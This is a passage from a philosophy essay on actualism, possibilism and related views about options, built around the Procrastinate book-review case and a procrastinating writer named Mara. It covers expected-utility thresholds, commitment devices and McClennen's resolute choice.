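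They also disagree with Portmore and Ross about a person's attitudes. Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* treats this question as essential to knowing which option is best. Portmore asks what someone would do if she had the right intentions, along with beliefs and desires she could permissibly have. On this view, if a man can ensure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it, the healthy dinner isn't an option for him at two o'clock.

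But the same rule can make dangerous actions look safe. In Cohen and Timmerman's example, General Ripper can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing happens. If he never presses it, an innocent man called Idris gets an electric shock. If he presses it only once, Idris gets the shock and the world ends. Ripper dislikes Idris so much that nothing he intends at noon will get him to press the button at 12:02, although he would press it both times if he were a decent man. Portmore's and Ross's views imply that he should press it at 12:01, which would end the world. Cohen and Timmerman say he should not press it at all.

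Their advice seems better for planning. Perhaps Procrastinate would write the review if he cared about the editor as much as he should, but he can't start caring more just by deciding to, at least not before he answers the email.

### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, restricts options even further, to the decisions a person can make now. He is interested in what someone ought to do given her beliefs, even if they are false. If a woman gives a friend with a headache pills that she has good reason to think are painkillers, she does what she ought to do in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison.

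Hedden thinks that an option for a person must meet three conditions. She must be able to do it, she must believe that she can, and whether it is an option must depend only on her beliefs and desires. Otherwise she might have no way of knowing what she ought to do. Deciding in January to accept and write a review can meet these conditions, but writing it in March does not, because that depends on much besides Procrastinate's state of mind in January.

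He can then compare his decisions by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by how likely he thinks it is, given the decision:

$$EU(\text{decision}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{decision})\,U(\text{outcome}_i)$$

Hedden uses this to solve Chisholm's Paradox, a puzzle in which doubts about one's own self-control seem to lead to conflicting obligations. It seems that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but also that he ought to decline, because he doubts that he will write. On Hedden's view, Procrastinate can decide in January to accept and write, but actually accepting and writing isn't an option then. He ought to make that decision only if he expects it to turn out better than deciding to decline, so there is one answer about what he ought to do instead of Jackson and Pargetter's two.

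A surprising consequence of Hedden's view is that only single decisions, not sequences of actions, can be rational or irrational. Suppose Procrastinate accepts and then decides every morning to start the next day. Each decision might be reasonable if he expects to do so. Hedden can't call the three wasted months irrational as a whole, but he can say that by the third week Procrastinate had plenty of evidence that he wouldn't start the next day, so his belief that he would was unreasonable.

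### If he won't write and if he can't

What Procrastinate can secure in January determines how much it matters whether his failure in March would be a choice or an inability. The table covers cases where he knows his own situation and won't write if he accepts. In the first column, the only reason he won't write is that he would accept without meaning to write.

| View | Deciding now to write would get him to write | He could write in March, but no decision now would get him to | He will be unable to write in March |
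|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write | Decline |
| Actualism | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept and write | Decline | Decline |
| Hedden | Decide to accept and write | Decide to decline | Decide to decline |

In the last two columns, Procrastinate fails to write by choice in one and through inability in the other. Only possibilists give him different advice in the two cases. The other views tell him to decline in both. So if he isn't a possibilist and knows that nothing he decides now will get him to write, he can answer the editor without first working out whether he would be weak-willed or unable.

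The last column applies only if he will be unable to write however he prepares. If he could write in March by first giving his laptop to a neighbour, a series of possible actions still leads to a finished review, and a possibilist will tell him to accept, hand over the laptop and write.

The difference between choice and inability also matters for blame. If Procrastinate could have written the review, the editor can reasonably complain that he declined because he didn't trust himself to write it. Timmerman and Cohen defend a hybrid view that allows for this complaint. It has a moral "ought", which requires the best that a person can do, and a practical "ought", which takes her shortcomings into account. Sometimes a person practically ought to do something morally wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. On this view, Procrastinate does wrong by declining, but he practically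 ought to decline. That sounds odd, but if a man avoids his nephew's wedding because he always gets drunk and starts a fight, we might be glad that he stayed away and still think he should have come and behaved himself.

### How likely does writing have to be?

The original story stipulates that Procrastinate won't write, but a real person rarely knows such a thing for certain. Some philosophers also think free actions require an open future, in which case there may not yet be any fact about whether he would write. Cohen and Timmerman later developed a view that allows for this in *Probabilism*.

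Let $p$ be the chance that he writes the review if he accepts. Accepting is then worth $10p + 0(1-p) = 10p$ on average, and declining is worth 5. So he should accept if $p$ is above one half. More generally, if the best outcome is worth $b$, declining is worth $d$ and the worst outcome is worth $w$, he should accept when

$$p > \frac{d - w}{b - w}$$

The threshold changes a lot with the stakes:

- *A good substitute.* If the editor can find someone almost as well qualified, so that declining is worth 9, he should accept only if he is more than 90% likely to write.
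- *No substitute.* If nobody else can review the book properly, and declining is worth 1, a chance of just over 10% is enough.
- *A costly failure.* If accepting and not writing is worth −90, because a student's career depends on it, he needs a chance above 95%.

Procrastinate should estimate $p$ from his record rather than from how determined he feels in January, since he probably felt just as determined about the last review. If he accepted 20 reviews in recent years and wrote 6 of them, a reasonable first guess is 30%, which makes accepting worth only 3.

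He might also use the estimate as an excuse. When he doesn't feel like writing, it is convenient to tell an editor "I'd only let you down", and he may believe it himself. One check is whether he would take an easy step that made him more likely to write. If he wouldn't, his unreliability probably isn't his main reason for declining.

Declining isn't his only alternative to accepting and hoping for the best. Suppose he could accept and sign a contract to pay a fine, worth 4 on the same scale, if he doesn't deliver. Whether that is a good idea depends on why he fails. If he usually fails by choice, the fine might raise his chance of writing from 30% to 90%. Accepting would then be worth

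$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 4 = 8.6$$

which is much better than declining. If he fails because he is unable to start, and the fine does nothing to change that, his chance stays at 30%, and accepting is worth

$$0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 4 = 0.2$$

which is worse than accepting without the fine. The fine makes accepting better than declining only if it raises his chance of writing above about 64%.

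He could instead work in a library with no internet connection. If that subtracts 1 from the value of accepting but raises his chance to 80%, accepting is worth 7. Like blocking Mara's videos, this could work whether he fails by choice or through inability. Someone who doesn't know why he keeps failing should therefore try removing the temptation before adding a penalty.

### Keeping the plan instead of predicting the failure

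Procrastinate's invitation is what decision theorists call a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines such a problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

At six o'clock, Mara can start writing or watch a video first. She would most like to watch one video to relax and then write. Her second choice is to start writing immediately. The worst outcome is to watch videos all evening, and after the first video she will want another.

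A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and takes them as given when deciding what to do now. If Mara is sophisticated, she expects to keep watching after the first video, so she doesn't start. This is how Strotz's consistent planner reasons, and how the actualist reasons about Procrastinate's review.

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which Strotz's model leaves out. A resolute Mara watches one video and then writes, because that was her plan. A resolute Procrastinate accepts and writes, so actualists and possibilists would give him the same advice.

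McClennen's main argument for resoluteness is that it leaves a person better off. The sophisticated Mara gives up a relaxing video, or pays for software to stop her after one, just to protect herself from what she would otherwise do later. The resolute Mara avoids these losses.

The usual objection is that a plan has no authority over Mara once her preferences have changed. When the first video ends, its pleasure is over, and if she now prefers another video to writing, it isn't clear why she should care what she preferred at six. McClennen can reply that people who reason this way predictably do worse over their lives, but that may not persuade someone deciding now whether to watch one more video.

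The objection has less force if Mara is akratic. It assumes that she now thinks watching another video is best, as she might if present bias has changed her judgement. If she is akratic, she still judges that she should write, so her current judgement and her plan agree. Her problem is that she may not carry out the plan, so she doesn't need McClennen to show that keeping it is rational.

McClennen's theory is less help with that. Adrian Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen's idea of commitment presupposes more basic psychological capacities, including memory and evaluation. A person can't carry out an earlier plan without them. Telling Mara to be resolute may therefore be telling her to do something she can't.

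It also gives her the same problem as Procrastinate. Her best option is to resolve to stop after one video and keep the resolution. Watching nothing is second best, and breaking the resolution is worst. Suppose these are also worth 10, 5 and 0. If she has kept such resolutions on two evenings out of ten, watching the first video is worth about 2, and she should skip it. If she has kept them on seven, it is worth about 7, and she can watch it.

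So some people who have trouble keeping plans can still be resolute, but only to the extent that their resolutions work. A sophisticated chooser can take this into account. If Mara knows that she usually keeps resolutions of the kind Holton describes, her prediction of what she will do should include the effect of making one.

Whether her lapses are choices also matters here. If she could stop after one video but often doesn't want to strongly enough, a resolution may give her another reason to stop, such as the shame of breaking it. If stopping takes more willpower than she has, that reason may not help, and she would do better to start writing at six without watching a video first.

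People can get better at keeping resolutions with practice, but they should practise when failure would do little harm. Procrastinate could agree to write a short notice of a minor book for an editor who has a replacement ready. If he delivers it, he has some reason to expect that he would deliver another. He would have less reason to expect that he would deliver a full review, because he would have three months to put it off.
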